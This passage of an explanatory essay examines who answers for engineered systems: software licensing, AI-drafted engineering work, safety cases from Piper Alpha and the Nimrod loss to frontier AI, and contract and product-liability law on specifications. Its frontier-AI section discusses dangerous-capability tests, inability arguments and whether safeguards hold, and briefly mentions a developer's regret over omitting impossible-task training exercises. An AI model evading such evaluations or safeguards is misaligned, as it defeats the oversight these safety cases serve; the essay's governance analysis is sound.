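Two Rice University professors who had opposed the scheme from the start reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that after four years it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it. A national software engineering examination followed in 2013, and NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board and NSPE among the bodies that developed it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which ran the examination, reported in 2018 that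 81 candidates had taken it over five annual sittings and that 19 had registered for the next. NCEES ended the examination after April 2019.

Hardly anyone wanted a software licence, but few people had a reason to apply while the industry exemption was in place, so those numbers don't show that a compulsory licence would have failed.

There is little evidence that licensing makes engineering safer. Knight and Leveson's task force concluded unanimously that licensing software engineers would be neither practical nor effective in protecting the public, but it relied on expert interviews and a review of the rules, and did not compare accident rates. The Rice professors were reporting impressions. Even in construction, the effect of licences would be hard to isolate because buildings are also subject to codes, permits and inspections. The Hyatt's engineers were licensed. The case does show that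 the licensing system could identify the people responsible and remove them, though this took until 1988.

### When an AI has written the draft

The profession has applied its existing rule to AI. Guidance from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that licensees may use if they oversee and review its output, and they remain responsible for any work they seal. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) uses an example to work through the harder details.

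An environmental engineer has lost the mentor who used to review drafts, and uses AI to help with two jobs. For a report on a groundwater contaminant, the engineer gathers the material, has the AI draft the text, and checks the key facts against journal articles. The engineer also uses AI to help prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site, but gives these only a cursory review. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and notices that the plans omit safety features that local regulations require.

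The ethics board decided that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, but it faulted the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into an open tool without permission and for not documenting the technical sources. It found that the engineer had lost responsible charge of the plans altogether. The board compared the AI to an intern and said that an engineer should set constraints beforehand, then question the output and understand it before accepting it. The opinion is inconsistent about whether to tell the client about the AI. In the discussion, the board says that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but it concludes that engineers have no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it.

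The ruling on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, which excludes merely reviewing work after it is done. The AI produced the whole first draft, and before that the engineer only supplied information and refined the prompts. The board accepted this because the engineer checked the draft thoroughly. If thorough checking is enough, a seal on an AI-drafted specification is only as reliable as the engineer's ability to check it.

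The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must oversee all the data that goes in and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Read strictly, this rules out using AI for anything the engineer could not have done alone. The rule should stop people from sealing work beyond their competence. It would have done little to prevent the Hyatt collapse, because Duncan did not do the calculations and nobody suggested that he was unable to do them.

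North Carolina's rule on records might have helped more. Engineers there should keep the inputs, outputs and validation procedures so they can later demonstrate responsible charge. In *Duncan*, the commission noted that the firm's files contained no record of a calculation Duncan said he had made. A board will need that kind of evidence to tell whether an engineer examined an AI's draft, because a well-written draft looks the same whether or not anyone has thought about it.

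Most of the newer guidance is softer. In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, noting that it had not become Idaho law or rule. In Canada, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI by engineers.

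In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a report for Ontario's engineers, Longo, Shannon and colleagues (2026) are more open about the drawback of requiring human approval. They imagine a city that uses AI to process building permits. They want the city to consider, when it adopts the system, whether the vendor, the city itself or the individual plan examiner would be accountable if the system missed a safety problem. Often the solution is to treat the AI's decisions as recommendations that a person must review and approve. They note that this makes accountability clear but limits how much of the work the city can automate.

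All these rules cover engineers who use AI to do engineering, not the people who decide what an AI system itself must do. NSPE's position is that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. To make that binding, states would have to narrow the exemption for company employees and would need something like a building code for the licence holder to sign against.

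## What does the owner of a safety case answer for?

A structural engineer can check a design against a building code and sign it, but nobody has written an equivalent code for AI. Regulators of other hazardous industries have faced the same problem, because a reactor or an oil platform may be one of a kind and the technology can change faster than the rules. In Britain, several of them require the company to argue in writing that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call that argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. Its owner has to show that the system, built as specified, will keep people safe where they use it, which takes more than showing that it meets the specification.

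### Claim, argument, evidence and setting

In *Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates flying by Britain's armed forces, says a safety case contains a claim that the aircraft is safe, a structured argument for that claim, supporting evidence, and a definition of the context in which all this holds. The argument takes priority because evidence that nobody has connected to the claim is "unexplained and therefore meaningless", however much of it there is.

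A safety case for the invented hospital's alert software might look like this:

- Claim: nurses learn of a deteriorating patient at least as reliably as they did with paper charts.
- Setting: a 30-bed ward, one make of finger sensor, and two nurses at night.
- Argument: here is every way in which the software could fail to raise an alert, and here is what prevents or catches each one.
- Evidence: test results, records of how often sensors come loose, and a trial with the night staff.

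Whoever writes this safety case could forget about missing readings, just as the analyst did. But a reviewer who knew the ward could read the case's list of failures and notice that the most common one was not on it. In Jackson's notation, verification compares the program with S, while a safety case has to defend the whole deduction from E and S to R.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that the claim must concern outcomes. A company can't establish it by showing that the design follows a standard or that the testers used the best techniques. The system is presumed unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

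Under a safety case regime, that presumption puts the burden on the company, which has to choose the precautions and justify its choice. Where a regulator writes detailed rules instead, the regulator has to work out which precautions are adequate, and a company that followed the rules has a good answer if the precautions prove inadequate.

The company only partly decides what "safe enough" means, because regulators typically set the objectives that a case must meet, as Buhl and colleagues point out. In Britain the usual objective is that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. ALARP sets no numerical threshold, so the law leaves it to the duty holder, the person or organisation it makes answerable for the risk, to decide whether a second sensor or a thicker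 wall is worth its cost on a particular system.

### From Piper Alpha to the offshore rules

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries took it up after their own disasters, the most influential of which was on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea.

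On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's firewalls could withstand burning oil but not an explosion. The operator, Occidental, had added gas processing to a platform designed for oil without upgrading the walls, so they would have failed even if they had been built exactly as designed.

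Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The existing rules mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, and an operator could comply with them without anyone examining the dangers of the platform as a whole. Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, and that offshore safety move from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, an installation could not operate until HSE had accepted its case, and later versions have kept that rule.

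The operator of a production platform is the duty holder both before and after HSE accepts its safety case, so acceptance does not transfer responsibility to HSE. An operator that ignores the safety procedures in its own case can commit an offence. In effect, the company writes a specification for its own conduct and is then legally bound to follow it. Habli and colleagues, drawing on Cullen's inquiry, think a safety case mainly benefits the company itself, which can use it to satisfy itself that it has understood its risks.

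### The loss of Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft circled over Piper Alpha that night and helped coordinate the rescue. Charles Haddon-Cave recalled this at a conference marking the disaster's 25th anniversary (*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013). Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had spent two years investigating how a Nimrod was lost.

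On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. Three design decisions, made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, had put that duct close to a source of leaking fuel.

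From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case, prepared from 2001 to 2005, should have revealed the danger.

Three organisations produced the case. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence office that managed the aircraft, was the customer. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the aircraft's manufacturers, wrote the first two phases, and the project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

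Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives an account of what each of them did:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hot duct, Hazard H73, was among them. Many entries had only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately didn't disclose how much it had left undone.
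- The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision. It didn't read the reports carefully, and signed them off. Then, in its own phase, it worked through the outstanding hazards and classed the hot duct as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ never clarified what its role was. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

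Each organisation could suppose that another had done the thinking. They could trust the manufacturer to know the aircraft, the customer to deal with whatever was still open, and the independent adviser to catch anything those two missed. Haddon-Cave found that they also all assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that this assumption turned the safety case into paperwork. There was already evidence against it, because a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were best placed to object, but hardly any of them knew that the safety case existed.

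Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is a strong claim, but a plausible one, because the dangerous duct was already a numbered item on the list. Someone only needed to finish the analysis, or to read it and notice that it was unfinished.

In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. His own review contradicts this. The ministry's team made the fatal classification in the phase it did itself, so bringing the writing in-house would not have been enough.

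### What Haddon-Cave recommended about ownership

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and have the regulator and the armed services write them, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft was safe. Witnesses had raised similar problems at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which Lord Cullen also led. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who told that inquiry that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

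Haddon-Cave's most surprising recommendation in *Nimrod Review* (2009) was that the regulator should own each aircraft's safety case, while project teams kept it up to date. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up the MAA in April 2010, but it agreed to this one only "in principle". According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the MAA does not own the safety cases. It checks them at the start and audits them afterwards, while the commands that fly the aircraft manage them.

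The government was probably right. The owner of a safety case has to defend it to somebody, and a regulator that owned the case would be judging its own work. Haddon-Cave himself held that regulation should be independent of operation, which is hard to reconcile with having the regulator own the operator's safety case.

The government did adopt his proposal for named duty holders, and the MAA built its ownership rules around them. Under *Air System Safety Cases*, a case has one owner at a time. The official in charge of the programme owns it while the ministry is buying the aircraft. Before the aircraft enters service and puts anyone's life at risk, ownership passes to the operating duty holder, a senior commander responsible for flying it. The duty holder must review the case at least once a year, and a successor must review it on taking over. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft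 in different ways, each owns a separate case, because the safety argument includes the setting in which the aircraft is used.

The operating duty holder also issues a safety statement, which Atherton (2014) describes as a formal, personal declaration that every risk to life from the system is at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the duty holder withdraws the statement, flying stops. Under a related rule, *RA1020 Issue 13*, duty holders challenge any proposal from a supporting organisation that could undermine the safety case.

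The duty holder has the authority to refuse to fly, which addresses Jack Gillum's complaint after the Hyatt collapse that he could not accept responsibility for people over whom he had no authority. This arrangement does less to ensure that the duty holder understands the safety case. Commanders change jobs every few years, and a new one inherits an argument that other people wrote about an aircraft that other people designed. The required review helps only if the commander reads the case carefully, as the project team failed to do with BAE's reports.

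No one knows whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues favour them, but concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. A bad safety case can be worse than none, as with Nimrod, where it gave three organisations a reason to stop looking for hazards.

### Separate cases for maker and user

In the military scheme, one owner hands the case to the next. England's health service instead requires two owners at once. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

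In the invented case, the supplier's officer would answer for the scoring rule and for what the software does with a blank reading. The hospital's officer would answer for what happens on the ward, including how often sensors fall off and who is there at night to notice. The supplier has to make its report available, so the hospital's officer could compare its assumptions with practice on the ward. Two people with clinical experience would then have a reason to ask about missing readings before the software is used on patients. The risk is that each would rely on the other, as the Nimrod organisations did.

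The Health and Social Care Act 2012 provides the legal basis for both standards. NHS England has been reviewing them, but they still apply to AI. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, NHS England expects the supplier to comply with DCB0129 and the hospital or surgery with DCB0160.

### The company behind a self-driving car

A passenger in a self-driving car can do little about how it drives, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reflects this. Before a vehicle can count as self-driving on British roads, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how it drives itself. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on, but they must still take over when the vehicle properly signals them to, and they keep other responsibilities, such as insurance. For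 vehicles that need nobody in the driving seat, the Act also requires a licensed operator, which has its own duties.

The Act thereby reduces, but doesn't remove, the danger Porter and colleagues describe, that people will blame the nearest human. The immunity covers only authorised vehicles, so it would not protect a safety driver testing an unauthorised one, as the Uber driver in Arizona was.

The Act also makes the government, not the company, set the standard of safety. The government must publish safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The company has to satisfy the authorities that its vehicle can drive safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for. The Law Commissions, whose joint review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act leaves such details to regulations.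 The government has said it aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

"Careful and competent" is clearer than ALARP, but an engineer still can't write code from it. A careful driver passing a parked van slows down without calculating anything, because a child might step out from behind it. The company has to choose the car's speed and its distance from the van, and under the Act it will have to answer for those choices.

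### Safety cases for advanced AI

Buhl and colleagues propose using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer, preferably an independent one, tests the argument and reproduces some of the evidence. The decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, then decides whether to go ahead. As an example objective, they suggest that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people should be below one in ten million per year.

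Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on what they call inability arguments, which hold that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it lacks the skills. Dangerous-capability tests supply the evidence. Developers already check models against their own thresholds before release, but a safety case also requires them to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. As models improve, inability arguments will fail for more of them. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards hold, or that the model won't use the skills it has, and Buhl and colleagues say that no well-established method yet supports either argument.

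If no regulator has set the objectives, the developer may choose them, and the reviewer should assess that choice as well. The developer then builds the system, decides what counts as safe and picks the argument, so the reviewer is the main check, as QinetiQ was.

The setting of a general-purpose model is also hard to specify, because millions of people use it for purposes that nobody listed. An aircraft's duty holder, by contrast, knows roughly where it will fly. Buhl and colleagues accept that examining every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim. They think that safety cases are, for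 now, most useful for decisions inside companies.

Habli and colleagues developed the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", to bring the setting back into the safety case. They object that work on frontier AI examines the model in isolation, when any harm will depend on the system and the people around it. Their safety case has four linked parts, covering the ethical trade-offs, the wider system, any models trained for one purpose, and any general-purpose model. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The clinical claim is that it won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. The technical claim is that training penalised the model for doing so. The safety case has to connect the two claims because each is of little use without the other.

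A developer's safety case can only be one part of someone else's. The developer can't know how a particular ward runs, and the hospital can't inspect how the developer trained the model. A hospital that used a general-purpose model would need the developer's argument in enough detail to build its own safety case on it, as DCB0160 assumes it will have from an ordinary supplier.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further and argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the name of the safety case without most of the method. (Habli is an author of both papers, so the criticisms are not independent.) Their main complaint is that most of the AI proposals justify a release after training is over, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. In established practice, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are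 safe to fly, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also find faults in construction, such as a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two.

The complaint is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, though they say much less about this than about the release decision. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training plan nearly as confidently as engineers can calculate from a drawing how much load a wing will bear. Tests will therefore have to count for more.

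But Feakins and colleagues seem right on the central point, and Anthropic's regret over how it trained Claude Mythos 5 supports them. A safety case that began with training would have required someone to give a written justification for leaving out the exercises on impossible tasks, while Anthropic could still put them back.

Another objection is that safety cases make people think worse. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who holds that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave similarly called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to prove that an aircraft was safe. He wanted them to argue instead that specific risks are under control, and to say where they are not. That would suit AI developers better than a general claim of safety,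 which they can't yet support.

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to require a safety case before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. The nearest equivalent is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for such models. Developers that sign it agree to report to the EU's AI Office why they judge a model's most serious risks acceptable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies. The older regimes still apply when someone puts a model into a system those regimes already cover, such as a military aircraft or a hospital's software. An identifiable person or organisation must then own the safety case, but the owner may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

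## How does the law divide blame between whoever specified and whoever built?

Safety regulators can decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong, but most people who order or build things have only a contract, and a court decides afterwards who pays. In the United States, a customer who dictates how to do the work usually bears the loss if the builder complies and the result fails, while a builder who was free to choose the method bears it. English courts are more willing to hold builders to a result they promised, even if the customer's own design made that result impossible. Neither rule binds an injured person who was not part of the contract.

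### The sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

The American rule takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the new section's position, dimensions and materials. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, the sewer burst in several places during heavy rain and a high tide, flooding the excavation.

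The cause was a dam, about five feet high, in a larger sewer nearby, which forced most of the water into Spearin's section. The dam was missing from the plans, and neither side had known about it. Government officials knew the sewers there had overflowed before, but nobody had told Spearin. Repairs would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government accepted responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or took on the risk of another flood. After fifteen months of correspondence, the government cancelled the contract. The Court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered his unrecovered spending and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

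Ordinarily, a builder who agrees to do something possible for a fixed price bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties, such as ground that subsides. The Court thought Spearin might even have borne the risk of inadequate sewers if the contract had not mentioned moving one. But by prescribing the new section in detail, the government had given an implied warranty that a sewer built that way would be adequate. (Someone who gives a warranty has to pay if it proves false, however careful they were.)

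The contract did require Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until the government accepted it. The Court held that these general clauses did not displace the warranty, and that Spearin's duty to check the plans did not include judging whether they would achieve their purpose. He was therefore responsible for verification, and the government for validation. In Jackson's notation, the government had written S and also bore the risk of not knowing about the dam, which was part of E.

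### Design and performance specifications

Nearly every US state has since adopted or acknowledged the Spearin rule, according to *Spearin and Thorn* (Vella, Dracoulis and colleagues, 2025). Courts apply it only to design specifications, which set out how to do the work and leave the builder little choice. A performance specification sets out the result and leaves the method to the builder, who then bears the risk of not achieving that result.

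Most documents mix performance and design specifications. The National Academies' *Strategies for Implementing Performance Specifications*, a guide for people who commission public works, gives the example of a performance specification that requires a bridge builder to drive piles to a depth of 55 feet and a bearing capacity of 650 tons. Suppose the owner also forbids loosening the ground with water jets, which is a design specification, and the piles start to crack well short of the required depth. The builder now needs the jets, and the owner will probably have to pay for them because the owner's restriction made the work fail.

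The Federal Circuit's 2025 decision in *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* shows how finely courts distinguish design specifications from performance specifications. The agency that manages US government buildings had hired a company to finish and build a design that was about 30% complete. One drawing told the builder to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick, but the new foundation had to be between 43 and 53 inches thick. The court held that the instruction was definite enough to be a design specification, so the warranty covered it. The project's ventilation requirements were performance specifications, so the builder had to absorb the cost of meeting them, even though it said that compliant generators were too big for the space.

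Two months later, the same court, the Federal Circuit, ruled the other way in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025). The Army's drawing appeared to show a single large facility for managing stormwater, but Maryland required many small ones. The builder asked for $1.8 million to cover the change. It got nothing and had to return $418,406 that the Army had already paid, because the documents described the drawing as an approximation and required the builder to design a system that met local rules.

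Owners have tried to get the benefits of a design specification without the risk, for instance by stating that it is "for guidance purposes only". The National Academies report that this has not worked, because courts look at how much choice the builder had. The law on unfinished designs is less settled. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Who bears the risk of errors in design-build bridging documents* (2025) counts only a handful of reported cases in 30 years, most of which favoured the builder.

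The usual justification is that responsibility should follow control. A builder who must follow the plans can't fix their flaws, but the person who wrote them could have. By the same reasoning, either party can become responsible by taking control of the design. When a contractor persuaded the US Air Force to accept a different roof for a hangar in Alaska and the roof failed, the contractor had to pay for the repairs. In another case, the owner of a meat-packing plant interfered so much with the builder's design that a court treated the owner as practically the builder's partner and held that the interference broke the contract.

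### Obvious errors and express promises

A builder who notices a mistake in the plans and keeps quiet can't charge for it later. US federal contract law also requires bidders to ask about glaring errors and contradictions before they bid, but it is hard to decide what counts as glaring. In the *Balfour Beatty* case, the drawing showed an 18-inch foundation, while the government's consultants had calculated that it should be 24 inches thick. The contract appeals board thought the builder should have asked about the mismatch. The Federal Circuit disagreed, pointing out that the final slab was almost twice as thick as even the consultants had calculated.

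In an earlier case, the Army specified that a hangar's doors should lift from three points, and a note on the drawings told bidders to verify the details. The three-point system proved inadequate. The board ruled that the bidder had no duty "to ferret out" whether three points would spread the load properly. The duty to speak up therefore covers errors that a competent reader would notice in the documents, but seldom those that only a new calculation would reveal.

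The parties can also agree to change who bears the risk. In the Third Circuit's *Rhone Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Newman Glass Works* (1997), a general contractor told a glass company exactly which coated panels to install and which three manufacturers it could buy them from. The company complied, but the glue on the panels failed in the heat and the coating peeled off. A jury awarded the general contractor $225,691, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because the glass company had followed the specification. The appeals court reversed the judge's decision by two votes to one, holding that the glass company had expressly promised work "free from faults and defects" and that this promise overrode any implied warranty of the specification.

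Judge McKee, dissenting, objected that the promise was boilerplate. He relied on an 1897 case in which builders had promised Philadelphia a "complete and perfect reservoir", built it to the city's plans, and were not liable when it leaked. The dissent seems more faithful to *Spearin*, which cites the reservoir case with approval. Still, a company that signs a standard promise of defect-free work may be liable for defects even if it followed the customer's specification.

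### A wind farm and a number ten times too big

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). The energy company E.ON hired MT Højgaard (MTH) to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. Each foundation had a steel section weighing about 120 tonnes fixed to a steel pile with grout, which had to stop the section from sliding down the pile.

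E.ON required MTH to follow J101, an international standard published by the certification body DNV. J101 included an equation for the strength of a grouted joint, but the value it specified for the roughness of the steel was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the equation greatly overstated the strength. MTH relied on the result and left out shear keys, which would apparently have prevented the failure. DNV checked the design against its own faulty standard and approved it.

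MTH finished the work in February 2009. That year, similar joints began failing at another wind farm, and DNV discovered its mistake. In April 2010 the steel sections at Robin Rigg began to slip. MTH and its client agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who should pay.

The trial judge found that MTH had not been negligent but was liable anyway, because E.ON's technical requirements also stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The Court of Appeal reversed this, calling that sentence "too slender a thread" for such a heavy obligation when the rest of the contract pointed to J101. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's result.

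The court relied on the contract's wording. MTH had promised that the works would be fit for their purpose, which the contract defined by reference to the technical requirements, including the sentence about a 20-year lifetime. Those requirements were expressly minimums, and they made MTH responsible for identifying where the design needed to be more rigorous. The instruction to follow J101 therefore did not conflict with the promised lifetime. MTH could have satisfied both by assuming smoother steel than J101 did, and where two requirements differed, the stricter one prevailed.

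The court also drew on older cases. In 1885, Scottish judges held a shipbuilder liable for a ship that could not carry the promised 1,800 tons, although no ship built to the model the customer had approved could have carried them. The court concluded that courts in Britain and Canada tend to enforce the promised result and leave the risk with a builder who accepted a design that could not achieve it. It added that each contract must be read on its own terms. In some contracts, the promised criteria may apply only to the parts of the design that the customer did not prescribe.

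One justification for this harsh outcome is that MTH promised a result and could have charged for the risk or refused it. MTH also had some control, because the contract let it decide whether to use shear keys. Vella and colleagues suggest another justification, that a builder can review the customer's design before agreeing to it, but this is weaker here because DNV itself had missed the error.

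American courts enforce express promises too. When a US company guaranteed that a power plant's emissions would stay below a set limit and then argued that meeting the limit was impossible, the court held it to the guarantee. The two countries differ more when the contract promises no particular result. In 1876, the House of Lords rejected a claim by the builder of London's Blackfriars Bridge, who had lost time and money because the City's design for the foundations did not work. The judges held that the City had given no implied warranty that its design would work. An American builder would probably win on similar facts.

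### When the finished product injures a stranger

Contract rules divide a loss between the people who signed the contract. A patient or passenger, who hasn't signed it, can instead sue for negligence or under product liability law.

US product liability law distinguishes two kinds of defect that correspond roughly to faulty building and wrong specification. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if it matches the design but the design is not reasonably safe. To prove a design defect under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement, the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either test, a maker can't defeat the claim just by proving that it built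 the product as designed.

A maker who followed the buyer's design has a better defence. Under the traditional negligence rule, a company that builds to a customer's plans doesn't have to second-guess them. It is liable only if the plans are so obviously dangerous that a competent maker would have noticed. This resembles the duty to point out glaring errors in a contract. The states disagree about whether the defence also applies to strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. New Jersey's highest court has allowed such a claim against a company that rebuilt a factory machine to its owner's plans without adding safety devices.

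The defence is strongest when the buyer is the US government. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and a jury awarded him $725,000. He blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards and so could not be pushed open against the water. He also claimed that Sikorsky had botched a repair to the flight controls, which would have been a building error, but an appeals court found too little evidence that Sikorsky rather than the Navy had done the faulty work.

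The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) held that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The approval and conformity conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question. The Court added the duty to warn because suppliers would otherwise have an incentive to hide what they knew. It sent the case back so the lower court could clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky did not meet the conditions.

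The rule rests on the government's immunity. Injured people generally can't sue the US government over its policy choices, such as trading safety for combat performance, and the Court reasoned that suits against contractors would make the government pay for those choices through higher prices. As a result, nobody may have to compensate the family. Justice Brennan, dissenting, warned that the required approval might be only "a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect. His objection applies equally to the manager who signed the hospital's specification.

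The Court rejected a stricter test, under which a contractor escapes liability only if it played little or no part in the design, or if it warned the government of the risks and of safer alternatives it could reasonably know about, and the government told it to go ahead anyway. The majority said this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but did not fit the purpose of protecting government decisions. Private buyers have no government immunity to protect, so the rejected test may be a better model for them.

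Later decisions have limited the *Boyle* defence. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan sued a military contractor. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that federal law did not block such a claim if the government neither required nor authorised what the contractor did.

### An instruction, a specification and a threshold

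To apply these rules to AI, suppose the invented hospital had written its own specification for the alert software and hired a software company, which built it with a coding agent.

The hospital might have written only "Build software that tells nurses when a patient is getting worse," which is a pure performance specification. The company would then have to choose the scoring rule and how to handle missing readings, and would bear the risk of choosing badly. But the hospital might struggle to prove a breach, since "getting worse" could mean many things.

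A detailed specification shifts some of the risk back to the hospital. If it sets the points for each abnormal reading and requires an alert at a total of seven, those requirements are design specifications. If seven proves too high, an American court would probably make the hospital bear the loss, unless the company had also promised that the software would be fit for its purpose. An English court would also look for such a promise, and would be more willing to enforce it.

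Blame is harder to assign when the specification doesn't say how to handle missing readings. The omission is a specification error by the test used earlier, but it also leaves the builder a choice. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the machine. State law could still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer could comply with both the order and the law. Similarly, the company could make its program raise an alarm when readings stop and still follow the hospital's document. The company should arguably bear the loss, even though the hospital made the error, because any program has to do something with a blank reading.

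Suppose the hospital requires the software to flag at least 95% of the deteriorating patients in last year's records. This is a numerical performance specification, like the ship's 1,800 tons. A company that reaches only 90% has broken its promise, however hard it tried. If the software passes the test but then catches only 80% of such patients on the ward, whether the company has broken its promise depends on whether it promised a test score or a result on the ward. Contracts for AI systems should specify which of the two the company is promising.

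A threshold also allows for some failures. J101 set a target annual probability of structural failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and the UK Supreme Court thought that a promise to design for a 20-year lifetime should be read as allowing for that risk. A court could likewise decide that one missed patient does not prove a breach of the 95% promise. However, the patient never agreed to that threshold and could still argue that a reasonable alternative design would have raised the alarm. The threshold would also do little to protect the company under a rule like *Boyle*'s, because the hospital would have approved a score without considering the feature that caused the harm.

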